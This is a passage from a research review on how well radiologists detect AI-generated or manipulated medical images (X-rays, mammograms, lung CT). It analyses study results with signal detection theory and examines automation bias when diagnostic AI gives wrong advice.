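The readers correctly identified 92.4% of the genuine images and 48.7% of the images that gpt-image-2 made from text alone. The average, about 71%, is close to the 70% that Tordjman and colleagues' readers achieved on RoentGen's chest X-rays. When gpt-image-2 started from a normal X-ray, the average fell to 61%. The two studies used different readers and images, so the comparison is only approximate, but it suggests that starting from a genuine image did more to make the fakes hard to spot than using the newer model did.

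The low recognition rates partly reflect caution. The readers, who hadn't been told what proportion of the images were synthetic, called only about 38% of the images synthetic, when four-fifths were.

Wang and colleagues then retested each reader on the fakes that the reader had missed and that were based on normal X-rays. They showed each fake beside the genuine diseased X-ray whose findings the model had copied, and asked which of the two was synthetic. The readers chose correctly 79% of the time for gpt-image-2 and 84% for the Gemini model. If they guessed whenever they didn't see a flaw, and were right half the time when guessing, they saw a flaw in roughly 58% and 69% of the pairs, respectively. Many of the missed fakes therefore had visible flaws that readers didn't notice until they had another image for comparison. Individual readers' accuracy ranged from 61% to 98% on the gpt-image-2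 pairs.

These forgeries resemble lesion insertion, but the model redrew the whole image rather than editing one area. The structural similarity between the gpt-image-2 forgeries and the normal X-rays they came from averaged only 0.68 out of 1. Adding disease would account for some of the difference, but probably not all of it. The experiment doesn't show how often the forgeries would have caused a misdiagnosis, because the readers were given the finding along with each image.

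### Mammograms made to look denser

A generative model can also change a genuine image's overall appearance without adding a lesion. *High-resolution synthesis of high-density breast mammograms*, the 2023 study whose six-level rating scale was mentioned earlier, used CycleGANs to make fatty breasts look extremely dense, to give cancer-detection models more images of dense breasts to train on.

Dense breast tissue can hide a tumour. *High-resolution synthesis of high-density breast mammograms* cites a sensitivity for mammography of 81–93% in fatty breasts and 57–71% in extremely dense ones. A mammogram altered to look denser could in principle be harder to diagnose even with the tumour still in it. However, the two breast radiologists (Readers A and B) and the surgical oncologist (Reader C) judged only whether the images were genuine.

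The researchers trained separate CycleGANs on British, Swedish and Portuguese mammograms. The table gives each reader's AUC for distinguishing the CycleGANs' output from genuine dense mammograms.

| Training images and view | Reader A | Reader B | Reader C | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| British, CC | 0.580 | 0.576 | 0.689 | 0.615 |
| British, MLO | 0.664 | 0.893 | 0.673 | 0.743 |
| Swedish, CC | 0.651 | 0.887 | 0.489 | 0.675 |
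| Swedish, MLO | 0.718 | 0.758 | 0.636 | 0.704 |
| Portuguese, CC | 0.818 | 0.871 | 0.784 | 0.824 |
| Portuguese, MLO | 0.962 | 0.956 | 0.944 | 0.954 |

Each of the readers' scores is based on about 30 images, so chance alone could easily change it by 0.1. Even so, all three readers did best or nearly best on the Portuguese versions. The researchers attribute this to equipment, because the mammograms they altered and the British and Swedish training images all came from Hologic machines, while the Portuguese set contained old digitised films from a different manufacturer. But their Portuguese CycleGAN was also trained on only 98 images covering both views, whereas each of the others had at least 366 images of a single view. This difference in training could explain the readers' better scores on the Portuguese versions just as well.

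The researchers wanted to know whether the anatomy looked plausible, so they shrank every image to at most 532 pixels in height to hide the checkerboard patterns and blur that CycleGANs leave behind. The smaller size probably explains much of the contrast with the Zurich study, where visible checkerboards made the larger fakes recognisable. These mammograms might also have been easier to recognise as fake at full size.

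Readers have done worse on mammograms that a model generated from scratch. The same paper describes two earlier studies of such images. In the study by Zakka and colleagues, four radiologists averaged an AUC of 0.54. In the study by Korkinof and colleagues, which used a generator trained on more than 400,000 mammograms, 55 radiologists and 62 other readers could not tell synthetic mammograms from genuine ones. In *MAM-E*, a radiologist with 30 years of experience scored 0.49 on mammograms from a diffusion model. Fully generated mammograms are not necessarily easier to recognise than altered ones, at least at reduced size. The quality of the generator and the amount of training data seem to matter more than whether the image was fully generated or altered.

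### Nodules with and without their surroundings

Some early tests used generated lung nodules. In *How to Fool Radiologists with Generative Adversarial Networks?*, Chuquicusma, Hussein and colleagues (2017) showed two radiologists 18 screens, each with 36 small two-dimensional images of nodules without the surrounding lung. Each screen contained real nodules, generated nodules or both.

They report that several generated nodules passed as real on 67% of the screens shown to one radiologist and on 100% of those shown to the other. The radiologist who was fooled on every screen also accepted 94% of the genuine nodules, so he or she may simply have called most nodules real. The other accepted only 59% of the genuine nodules. The two gave the same answer for just 45% of the nodules, while two people guessing at random would have agreed on about half. The researchers had also run a noise-removing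 filter over the images, which may have erased some of the evidence that nodules were generated.

Radiologists in a clinic see a nodule within the surrounding lung, which should make a synthetic one easier to recognize. Kannan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Controllable Lung Nodule Synthesis via Histogram-Regularized Latent Diffusion Models*. One radiologist judged 50 genuine nodules and 50 that a diffusion model had inserted into genuine CT scans, first as tight crops and then within the whole scan.

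| | Tight crop | Whole scan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inserted nodules recognised | 30 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
| Genuine nodules called synthetic | 14 of 50 | 22 of 50 |
| Overall accuracy | 66% | 56% |

Kannan and colleagues take the drop as a sign that their model put the nodules in believable places and matched them to the surrounding tissue. A difference of ten answers from one radiologist could also be chance. But there is no sign that seeing the rest of the lung helped, so context may not expose a local edit.

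Context did seem to help some readers in *Synthetic Breast Ultrasound Images* (2024), where three of the six had higher AUCs on whole images than on cropped lesions. This result probably differs from Kannan and colleagues' because the whole ultrasound image was synthetic, so the surrounding tissue could also contain flaws. In their scans, the surroundings belonged to a real patient.

In two other tests, readers did about as well as guessing. In *Multi-Conditioned Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Model (mDDPM) for Medical Image Synthesis* (2024), three radiologists sorted genuine and generated lung CT images with 45.6% accuracy, and most of the images they called fake were real. In *Generative adversarial networks-based Image-to-Image translation allows tumor consistency prediction* (2026), a GAN converted standard MRI scans of patients with pituitary tumours into another type of MRI image.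 Two neuroradiologists judged about 19% of the synthetic images and about 17% of the genuine ones to be synthetic, so they accepted most images as genuine and could barely tell the two kinds apart.

### Signs that readers named, and local edits

Tordjman and colleagues' readers most often named overly smooth bones with an outer layer of uniform thickness as signs of a generated image (47% of cases, according to Hall), followed by uniform grain or noise (35%) and slightly unnatural soft tissue (30%). The researchers also mention left-right symmetry, and Tordjman adds unnaturally straight spines, very regular blood vessels and overly clean fractures, often on only one side of the bone. He said in the RSNA release that such images "often look too perfect". The readers of the dense mammograms pointed to different flaws, including clumps of glandular tissue against the chest muscle, small dark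 holes and distorted nipples.

Most of these signs would be missing from a genuine image with one edited area, because the rest of the anatomy would be the patient's own:

| Sign in a generated image | What to expect in a local edit |
| --- | --- |
| Symmetrical lungs, very straight spine | The patient's normal irregularities remain |
| Uniform noise over the whole image | Genuine noise outside the edit, and perhaps a patch that doesn't match it |
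| Overly smooth bone | Absent unless the edit includes bone |
| A fracture that is too clean | Possibly still there, since it belongs to the inserted injury |
| Distorted nipple, tissue clumped against the muscle | Absent unless the edit reaches those parts |

Noise in a fully generated X-ray is suspicious because it is the same everywhere, but the clue to a local edit would be noise that differs in one spot. Noticing that difference may not be enough, as the stray remark about noise in Mirsky and colleagues' experiment showed.

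Flaws in how the model draws the disease are more promising clues. Wang and colleagues' readers recognised pneumothorax forgeries most often, even when the model had started from a normal X-ray (40% for gpt-image-2 and 43% for the Gemini model, against 30% and 38% for all four diseases). The researchers suspect that the models have trouble drawing the fine line at the edge of a collapsed lung, but they did not ask readers how they had recognised the forgeries. Such flaws could help readers notice disease that has been added to an image, but not disease that has been removed.

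Tordjman and colleagues acknowledge that later versions of GPT-4o and similar models may no longer produce signs such as smooth bones. A radiologist who had learned to look for these signs could then become more confident without becoming more accurate.

The readers of the dense mammograms found a synthetic image more realistic when it contained small calcifications, lymph nodes in the right places or the metal markers that doctors leave after a biopsy. An edited mammogram of a real patient would normally keep all of these features.

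## How well readers separate fake from genuine images, and what warning and training change

Radiologists in two of the X-ray experiments were about equally good at telling fake from genuine images when both missed fakes and false alarms are counted. Tordjman and colleagues' radiologists missed about one in five generated X-rays, but they also rejected about three in ten genuine ones. Wang and colleagues' radiologists missed more than half of the generated X-rays but rejected fewer than one in twelve genuine ones.

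### Skill and suspicion as two separate numbers

Signal detection theory separately measures how well a reader can tell altered images from genuine ones and how readily she says "fake". Suppose each image gives her an impression of fakeness that can be expressed as a number. Genuine images vary, so their scores form a bell curve, centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The scores for altered images form a second curve of the same width, centred on a higher number. She says "fake" whenever an image's score exceeds her cut-off.

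The distance between the centres of the two curves, called d-prime, depends on how perceptive the reader is and how good the fakes are. The cut-off depends on how much evidence she wants before calling an image fake.

Nobody can observe the curves directly, but the reader's answers show how much of each lies above her cut-off. For altered images this is the hit rate, another name for the share of fakes she recognises. For genuine images it is the false-alarm rate. The function z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so that z(0.50) = 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Then:

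d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The second number, c, is the criterion. It measures how far the cut-off lies from the midpoint between the two curves. At 0 the reader favors neither answer, and a positive value means she is reluctant to say "fake".

A reader who catches 84% of fakes but wrongly flags 50% of genuine images has a d-prime of 1. Readers who catch 50% of fakes with 16% false alarms, or only 16% with about 2% false alarms, have the same d-prime. A d-prime of 0 means guessing, 1 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.76, and 2 to about 0.92.

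### The Pittsburgh readers, recalculated

Zhou and colleagues report each of their five readers' accuracy on altered and on genuine mammograms. They do not report d-prime, but it can be calculated from these figures. Before training, Reader 1 recognised 29% of the altered images and rejected 6% of the genuine ones. Her d-prime is z(0.29) − z(0.06) = −0.55 + 1.55, or 1.0. Reader 2 recognised 51% of the altered images but rejected 35% of the genuine ones, which gives 0.03 + 0.39, or about 0.4. Reader 1 was therefore better at telling fake from genuine, even though Reader 2 caught far more fakes. With more than 200 images of each kind, chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

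| Reader | Altered images recognised, before → after training | Genuine images not accepted, before → after | d-prime, before → after | Criterion, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 29% → 30% | 6% → 15% | 1.0 → 0.5 | 1.1 → 0.8 |
| 2 | 51% → 65% | 35% → 51% | 0.4 → 0.4 | 0.2 → −0.2 |
| 3 | 35% → 51% | 0.5% → 3% | 2.2 → 1.9 | 1.5 → 0.9 |
| 4 | 71% → 70% | 6% → 5% | 2.1 → 2.2 | 0.5 → 0.6 |
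| 5 | 44% → 27% | 39% → 35% | 0.1 → −0.2 | 0.2 → 0.5 |

Reader 4 recognised twice as many fakes as Reader 3 before training, but their d-primes are practically the same, meaning they were about equally able to tell fake images from genuine ones. Reader 3 recognised fewer fakes because she wanted much stronger evidence before she called an image fake.

Her d-prime is 2.2, based on one false alarm among the 215 genuine images. Zhou and colleagues give her accuracy on those images as 100%, but they also report 99% on the 179 without cancer, so she must have failed to accept at least one. If she had failed to accept more than one, the overall figure would not have rounded to 100%. A false-alarm rate of exactly zero would make d-prime infinite, and the usual correction, which counts half a false alarm, would give about 2.4. If she had rejected three more genuine images, her d-prime would have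 been 1.7.

The "unsure" answers also make the results less certain, because Zhou and colleagues counted them as wrong. A reader's false-alarm rate was therefore at most the share of genuine images she did not accept, and the d-primes in the table are minimum values. This matters most for Reader 1, whose use of "unsure" rose from 2% to 6% of images after training. If all those answers were about genuine images, her d-prime was about 1.5 before training and 1.3 afterwards, a much smaller fall than the table shows.

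Training looks less successful when measured by d-prime than by accuracy. Reader 2 recognised more fakes afterwards, but her d-prime fell from 0.41 to 0.36, so she had become readier to call any image fake without getting better at telling fake from genuine. Reader 5's d-prime was negative because she called genuine images fake more often than altered ones, but it was close enough to zero that she was probably guessing.

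Even Reader 3 may have improved only by becoming less cautious. Her accuracy rose from 67% to 75%, but her d-prime, which measures how well she could tell fake images from genuine ones, if anything fell. When half the images in a test are fake, a very cautious reader can gain accuracy just by becoming less cautious. Her skill may still have improved, because she may have answered "unsure" for some or all of the roughly seven genuine images she did not accept after training. If she did so for all of them, her d-prime could have reached 2.9.

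### The other experiments on the same scale

Cronshaw and Williams at the University of Edinburgh tested more radiologists than any other group. According to EMJ's *AI Images Challenge Radiology Detection Skills*, 182 radiologists took an online survey with 20 generated and 10 genuine images, including X-rays, CT and MRI. To make the generated images, the researchers adapted Stable Diffusion, a general-purpose image generator, using only 20 to 30 reference images for each type of scan or body region, nearly all showing normal anatomy.

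The radiologists recognised 75.0% of the generated images and 83.4% of the genuine ones. They were right about 91% of the X-rays but only 70% of the CT images, though with 30 images in all, a few unusually good or bad fakes could produce that gap. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images* reports that only 24% of them recognised one head CT as generated. They were almost equally confident about generated images (3.50 out of 5) and genuine ones (3.56).

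The table shows d-prime values calculated from the results of several informed readings. For Tordjman and colleagues, the calculation uses the overall accuracy of 75% and the one-in-five miss rate that the lead researcher gave Hall.

| Readers and images | Fakes recognised | False alarms | d-prime |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cronshaw and Williams, several scan types | 75% | 17% | 1.6 |
| Tordjman and colleagues, GPT-4o X-rays | about 80% | about 30% | 1.4 |
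| Wang and colleagues, all generated X-rays | 45% | 8% | 1.3 |
| The same, gpt-image-2 starting from a normal X-ray | 30% | 8% | 0.9 |
| Ten readers of GAN-made body CT images | 52% | 33% | 0.5 |
| Mirsky and colleagues, removed nodules | 7% | 22% | −0.7 |

The last row is based on 2 correct detections among 30 removals and 5 false alarms among 23 places where nothing had been removed. With so few answers, the negative value cannot be distinguished from zero.

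These are pooled rates, which tend to understate a typical reader's ability when some readers call images fake more readily than others. The Pittsburgh readers' average rates from before training give a d-prime of about 0.8, but their individual d-primes average 1.2. The formula also assumes two bell curves of equal width, which nobody has checked for fake medical images. For both reasons, differences of a few tenths between studies mean little.

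Even so, the three studies of wholly generated images in the top rows have similar results. The recognition rates of 45% and 80% mainly reflect how willing the readers were to say "fake". Wang and colleagues' readers agreed only weakly on which images were fake, especially for images based on a normal X-ray, where one pair of readers agreed no more often than expected by chance. If the same flaws had been obvious to all the readers, they would have agreed much more.

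### Why readers who expect nothing notice so little

All of those readers knew that some images might be fake. A radiologist who does not expect fakes effectively has no cut-off for calling an image fake, because she is not considering that possibility.

Mirsky and colleagues attribute the fact that their uninformed radiologists reported almost nothing suspicious to inattentional blindness, the effect behind the gorilla experiment described earlier, because the radiologists were busy looking for large nodules. Most demonstrations of the effect had used untrained people doing unfamiliar tasks. *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (Drew and colleagues, 2013) tested whether experts doing familiar work were less susceptible, and most of the radiologists still missed the gorilla.

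A reader searching for nodules looks for small, bright, roundish spots and disregards nearly everything else, which makes fast reading possible. She is not looking for mismatched noise or overly smooth bone, and if she does notice them, she can attribute them to something ordinary, such as a noisy scanner. Hults and colleagues add that finding one abnormality can make a radiologist less likely to notice others. This might help an attacker who inserts a lesion, because a reader who finds it may look less closely at the rest of the scan, but none of the experiments on fake images tested this.

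Non-radiologists also overlook gorillas in medical images. *Inattentional blindness in anesthesiology* (De Cassai, Negro and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 699 clinicians from 17 countries through Facebook, asking how they would manage the anaesthetic for five simulated patients, given their test results. The last patient's chest X-ray contained a gorilla. Only 34 respondents reported it, according to Hults and colleagues, and experience made little difference. More may have seen it without mentioning it, since the questions were about anaesthesia.

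Seven of the 17 radiologists in Tordjman and colleagues' study noticed generated images without a warning, a far better result than in Mirsky and colleagues' study. The task probably helped, since rating technical quality draws attention to grain and texture, and the researchers asked about anything unusual. The images were also entirely generated, whereas an edited CT scan is almost entirely genuine. The detection rate is therefore likely to be lower in a busy clinic, where nobody asks radiologists whether an image looks unusual.

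No experiment has shown comparable groups of radiologists the same images with and without a warning. Tordjman and colleagues' readers had already seen the GPT-4o images once before they were warned, and Mirsky and colleagues' readers had already read 80 scans, so practice may explain some of what they noticed afterward. Once warned that scans could be fake, Mirsky and colleagues' readers misdiagnosed fewer of the inserted nodules, but they could not locate the removed ones.

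### What training has achieved so far

The most encouraging Pittsburgh result is that two readers got better at recognising removed cancers after training. Reader 4 recognised 84% of the removals, up from 68%, and Reader 3 recognised 59%, up from 34%. Neither raised many more false alarms. But there were only 38 removals before training and 37 afterwards, so Reader 4's gain is about five images. Readers 2 and 5 got worse at recognising removals.

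One of the three radiologists in Mirsky and colleagues' study discovered a pattern that revealed several of the alterations. Mirsky and colleagues take this as a sign that educating radiologists could stop some attacks. Teaching this pattern could help for as long as attackers use a generator that leaves it. The researchers did not teach it to the other two radiologists to see whether their detection improved.

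Wang and colleagues suggest showing trainees fake and genuine X-rays side by side, because their readers recognised most of the fakes they had previously missed when they saw them in such pairs. The reader knows that one X-ray in each pair is fake and has to choose, so the result depends much less on how willing they are to call an image fake. The most experienced reader had missed 190 of the 320 gpt-image-2 forgeries based on a normal X-ray, but picked out 187 of those 190 in pairs. This reader could evidently see the difference, but had needed either a comparison or more confidence to say "fake". The least experienced reader had missed 305 and picked out 187 of those in pairs, or 61%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

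Practice with pairs of original and manipulated images may not help a reader judge a single image later. The Pittsburgh training used such pairs, and there is no clear evidence that it raised anyone's d-prime. A flaw that is obvious next to the original may look normal without it. A mammogram has many smooth patches and odd strands of tissue, and the trainee still has to learn which of them occur in real breasts.

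Tordjman and colleagues consider it essential to train physicians to recognise synthetic X-rays, according to ReachMD's *Radiologists Miss Deepfake Radiographs in Reader Study* (2026). RSNA reports that they have published a set of fake X-rays with interactive quizzes. They also caution that knowing the typical signs may not be enough, according to Murphy's *Both radiologists and AI struggle to identify 'deepfake' X-rays*. Neither they nor Cronshaw and Williams tested whether training works, and it is hard to find a controlled trial from 2025 or 2026 that compares trained clinicians with untrained ones. Such a trial would have to report false alarms as well as recognised fakes, because trainees might catch more fakes only by becoming more suspicious of every image. It would also have to include images from a generator the trainees had not practised on, because they might have learned to spot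 only one program's quirks.

### Experience and reading time

Years of practice seem to do little to help radiologists tell fake images from genuine ones. Cronshaw and Williams found no effect of experience among 182 radiologists, and neither did Tordjman and colleagues among 17. Familiarity with AI made no difference in either study, according to AuntMinnie and JUCM.

Two of the smaller experiments hint that beginners do worse. In Pittsburgh, the reader with under a year in breast imaging had the lowest d-prime. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the reader with 4 years' experience recognised only 12% of the forgeries based on normal X-rays, while those with 13, 16 and 20 years recognised 51%, 30% and 43%. But each hint comes from a single reader, and Wang and colleagues don't report false alarms for each reader, so the 12% may partly reflect reluctance to call an image fake. The Edinburgh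 result is stronger evidence on this question, at least for fully generated images.

Zhou and colleagues nevertheless write that people will need more clinical experience to screen images before an AI model reads them. They reason that their least experienced readers, Readers 4 and 5, benefited least from the training. That description fits Reader 4 poorly, because Reader 4 had the highest accuracy both before and after training. Experience might even make an inserted lesion more persuasive. In Mirsky and colleagues' experiment, the fake nodules seemed more malignant to the more experienced radiologists, although with only three radiologists the pattern could easily be chance.

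Working in the relevant specialty helps slightly. In the Edinburgh survey, radiologists whose specialty matched the image were right 80.7% of the time, compared with 76.9% for the others. That gain of about four percentage points would still leave most of the errors. Bone and joint specialists in Tordjman and colleagues' study also had an advantage. Specialists know what normal anatomy looks like in one part of the body, and this is plausibly more useful for spotting a badly drawn bone than years of general experience.

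Spending longer on an image doesn't seem to help readers spot fakes. The two slowest Pittsburgh readers were the least accurate, and Mirsky and colleagues' radiologists missed most of the removed nodules despite spending about 10 minutes on each scan. But nobody has randomly assigned readers to short or long reading times, so more time may still help.

### When nearly every image is genuine

In most of these tests, between half and four-fifths of the images were fake. The share would presumably be tiny in a hospital, so an image that a reader called fake would be less likely to actually be fake than in these tests.

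Suppose one image in 10,000 is fake, a figure used only for illustration because nobody knows the real one. A million images then include 100 fakes. Before training, Reader 4 recognized 71% of fakes and wrongly flagged 6% of genuine images. A reader who performs the same way catches 71 of the 100 fakes but also flags about 60,000 of the 999,900 genuine images, so only about one in 850 of her alarms is correct.

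| Performance | Fakes caught, of 100 | Genuine images flagged | Alarms for each fake caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reader 4 before training | 71 | 60,000 | 850 |
| Reader 3 before training | 35 | 4,700 | 130 |
| Reader 3 after training | 51 | 30,000 | 590 |
| Wang and colleagues' readers | 45 | 76,000 | 1,700 |

In Wang and colleagues' test, where 80% of the images were synthetic, 96% of the "synthetic" judgements were right. With the same two error rates, nearly all "synthetic" judgements in this imaginary hospital would be wrong. Wang and colleagues warn that these judgements would be less reliable where fakes are rare.

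Reader 3's two rows show how a test full of fakes can mislead. Her accuracy rose after training, but her alarms would have become several times less trustworthy in practice, because the extra false alarms matter far more than the extra catches when almost everything is genuine. (Her rate before training rests on a single genuine image, so the size of the change is uncertain.)

A reader could raise fewer false alarms by calling an image fake only when she is more certain, but she would also miss more fakes. If one image in 10,000 is fake, half of her alarms will be correct only if her hit rate is 10,000 times her false-alarm rate. With Reader 4's d-prime of 2.1, the bell-curve model predicts that she would then catch only about one in every 1,000 fakes. The model may well be wrong this far out in its tails, but a stricter cut-off or a somewhat better ability to spot fakes still wouldn't solve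 the problem.

People become more cautious about reporting what they are looking for when it is rare, so they miss more of it. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammography cases with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists read the same cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12%. Fakes would be rarer than cancer, and radiologists would not be looking for them or regularly learning of real cases, so recognition rates from tests in which half the images are fake probably overstate what the same readers would catch at work.

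If readers became more cautious about calling images fake, they would also raise fewer false alarms than the table suggests. The Pittsburgh readers did not become cautious in the session that contained only genuine images, where three of the five called about 40% or more of them fake. But they had been asked to judge whether images were real, and they received no feedback during the 100 images that would have shown them there were no fakes. Radiologists at work would quickly learn that fakes are rare, because almost every alarm they raised would turn out to be false, and many would probably stop raising alarms after a few months.

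A reader's judgement that an image is fake is much more reliable when there is already another reason to suspect the image. If an image has a one in ten chance of being fake, a reader who performs like Reader 4 is right 57% of the time when they flag it as fake.

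## When the AI and the radiologist face the same manipulated image

A radiologist who takes a manipulated image for genuine can still protect the patient if she diagnoses it correctly where the AI does not. How much protection this gives depends on how often both misdiagnose the same image:

P(both fail) = P(AI fails) × P(reader fails, given that the AI fails)

The second term is the radiologist's error rate on only the images that mislead the AI, which can differ a lot from her overall error rate. Suppose the AI misses 20 of 100 cancers and the radiologist misses 10. If their errors are unrelated, she misses a tenth of the AI's 20, so 2 cancers go undetected. If both miss the same faint tumours, all 10 of her misses may be among the AI's 20, and 10 cancers go undetected.

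A successful attack pushes the first term towards 1, so the patient's safety comes to depend almost entirely on the second.

### How the kind of alteration changes the overlap

A pixel perturbation leaves the lesion visible, so a radiologist reading without the AI should err about as often as on the genuine image. Foote and colleagues' test with tissue patches gives a rough figure for how often both the AI and the human fail. Their model misclassified all 20 perturbed patches and the pathologist missed the tumour in 2 of them, so both failed on 10%. The pathologist did no better on the unaltered patches.

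Inserting or removing a lesion gives the AI and the radiologist the same false evidence, so the second term can approach 1. Mirsky and colleagues published enough detail on their edited lung scans to check this for the readings in which the radiologists had not been warned about manipulation. The radiologists and the AI read the scans separately.

| Patients misdiagnosed, of 30 | AI | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 | Radiologist 3 |
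| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nodules inserted | 30 | 29 | 30 | 30 |
| Of these, shared with the AI | | 29 | 30 | 30 |
| Nodules removed | 26 | 28 | 27 | 26 |
| Of these, shared with the AI | | 24 to 26 | 23 to 26 | 22 to 26 |

For insertions, the AI was wrong about every patient and the radiologists were wrong in 89 of 90 readings, so both were wrong in those 89.

For removals, the published totals only give a range for the number of joint failures. Radiologist 1 diagnosed 2 of the 30 patients correctly. The AI missed the cancer in 26, so even if those included both of the patients she got right, she must have missed the other 24 too. Across the three radiologists, between 69 and 78 of the 90 readings were joint failures (77% to 87%), so the second term is between 88% and 100%. The AI and the radiologists each failed on nearly every removal, so unrelated errors would have produced about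 70 joint failures. The overlap therefore doesn't mean that the same removals were especially hard for both.

On the 20 untouched scans in the same trial, the AI made no errors and the radiologists made one error in 60 readings, so the AI and a radiologist never misread the same scan.

Adding more radiologists would not have helped much. At least 29 of the 30 insertions misled the AI and all three radiologists. On the removals, the AI and the radiologists together made only 13 correct diagnoses, so at least 17 of the 30 patients had a cancer that all four missed. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* (2026) notes that sending disagreements to a further reader can correct an AI's error only if the human readers don't share it. Here there would often have been no disagreement to send.

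This calculation isn't possible for the mammogram experiment by Zhou and colleagues, because their readers judged only whether images were real. The published totals also don't show how often an edit both reversed the AI's answer and passed a reader as genuine. The edits reversed the AI's answer on 69% of the images it had classified correctly, and Reader 4 failed to recognise 29% of the altered images before training. If both figures described the same images, the overlap could be anything from zero to 29%. For Reader 1, who failed to recognise 71%, it could be anything from 40% to 69%. However, the figures don't describe the same images, because the AI's figure comes from the test set, while the readers' images came from a mixture of the test set and another set.

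### When the AI's answer is on the screen

In all of these counts, the reader worked without the AI's answer. In a clinic she often sees it, and automation bias can lead her to accept the AI's mistake. It is hard to find an experiment that shows radiologists both an attacked image and the AI's wrong answer about it. The closest experiments pair genuine images with wrong advice. They resemble a pixel perturbation because in both cases the image still shows the correct evidence and only the advice is wrong.

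In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists assigned a BI-RADS category to 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. The first 10 suggestions were all right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Readers | Correct category when the advice was right | Correct category when the advice was wrong |
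| --- | --- | --- |
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced readers averaged more than 15 years of practice, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), but they still gave the wrong category more than half the time after wrong advice. The inexperienced readers were the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high.

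These figures overstate the harm, though. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the table compares wrong advice with right advice, and some of the gap must exist because right advice helped. An answer in the neighbouring category also counted as wrong, which is a stricter test than whether the radiologist would have missed a cancer.

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, compared radiologists' readings with and without AI results. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest radiographs in four sessions at least a month apart, first alone and then three times with sham AI results. Half of the radiographs showed lung cancer. The sham AI results labeled 4 of the cancers normal and 8 of the healthy radiographs abnormal, and were correct for the other 78. The researchers excluded one radiologist who had realized the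 cover story was false.

| Session | Cancers missed when the AI said "normal" | Healthy patients sent for CT when the AI said "abnormal" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result stays in the patient's file | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted afterwards | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Result stays in the file, with a box around suspicious areas | 20.7% | 80.5% |

The radiologists found nearly all of the four cancers when they read alone, but missed between a fifth and a third of them after false reassurance. With five readers and four cancers, each percentage in the middle column comes from only 20 readings, so the rise to 33% means about six extra misses. Bernstein and colleagues cite an older mammogram experiment that found an effect in the same direction. Readers with a computer aid reported 21% of the cancers the aid had missed, while readers without it reported 46%.

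### Real AI errors and experienced readers

Both of those experiments used invented wrong advice, but *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) used the actual mistakes of a commercial mammography AI. Ten readers from England's NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases while an eye tracker followed their gaze. Six weeks later they read the same cases with the AI's prompts. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI missed and 14 healthy women whom it flagged.

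On the 14 cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. The second term of the formula is the chance that a reader misses a cancer that the AI missed. If we treat the medians as rates, that chance was 29% when she read alone and 61% when she could see that the AI had flagged nothing. If a pixel perturbation hid 100 such cancers from the AI, the number missed by both the AI and the reader would roughly double, from 29 to 61.

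Practice can't easily explain the fall, since seeing the cases a second time should have helped, if anything. In *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, Hall (2026) quotes Taib and colleagues, who attribute the fall to reduced search effort. The readers' eyes settled on 0.44 places per second, compared with 0.47. This drop of about 6% seems too small to explain the loss by itself. Some readers may have looked directly at a cancer but dismissed it because the AI had not marked it.

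The opposite happened with the healthy women whom the AI had flagged. The readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so the false prompts did not lead to more unnecessary recalls. A low score beside a prompt may well reassure a reader, as an example in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* suggests. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something on one normal mammogram when they read alone, but only two did with the AI, whose three prompts carried scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Both results would also follow if the readers had become more reluctant to recall anyone in the second round, since they would then raise fewer false alarms and detect fewer of the missed cancers.

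Less experienced readers seem to handle an AI's false positives worse. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries, on 20 scans. Where the AI had marked a harmless variation as an aneurysm, the inexperienced readers' "unremarkable" ratings fell from 19 of 30 to 7 of 30. The moderately experienced readers' ratings fell from 18 to 14, and the very experienced readers' stayed at 19. Each group had only three readers, so the evidence is thin, but it fits the pattern in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment. Experience appears to protect readers better against an AI's false positives than against its failures to flag real abnormalities.

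Reading the image correctly may also not stop a doctor from following a wrong AI answer. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), radiology residents, who are doctors in specialist training, received wrong risk estimates for breast cases. In 19.4% of the cases where a resident had chosen the right BI-RADS category, the resident still changed the plan for the patient to suit the AI. This weakens the argument that a doctor will catch a pixel perturbation because the AI's answer contradicts the image, since she may see the contradiction and still follow the AI.

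A doctor can make the same error as an AI without deferring to it, because a hard case can mislead both in the same way. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), which tested family doctors rather than radiologists, checked for this by also recording what the AI would have suggested to doctors who never saw its output. When the AI was wrong, doctors who saw its suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations. Doctors who didn't see it did so in 19 of 47, and chance could explain the difference.

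### From wrong advice to a deliberate attack

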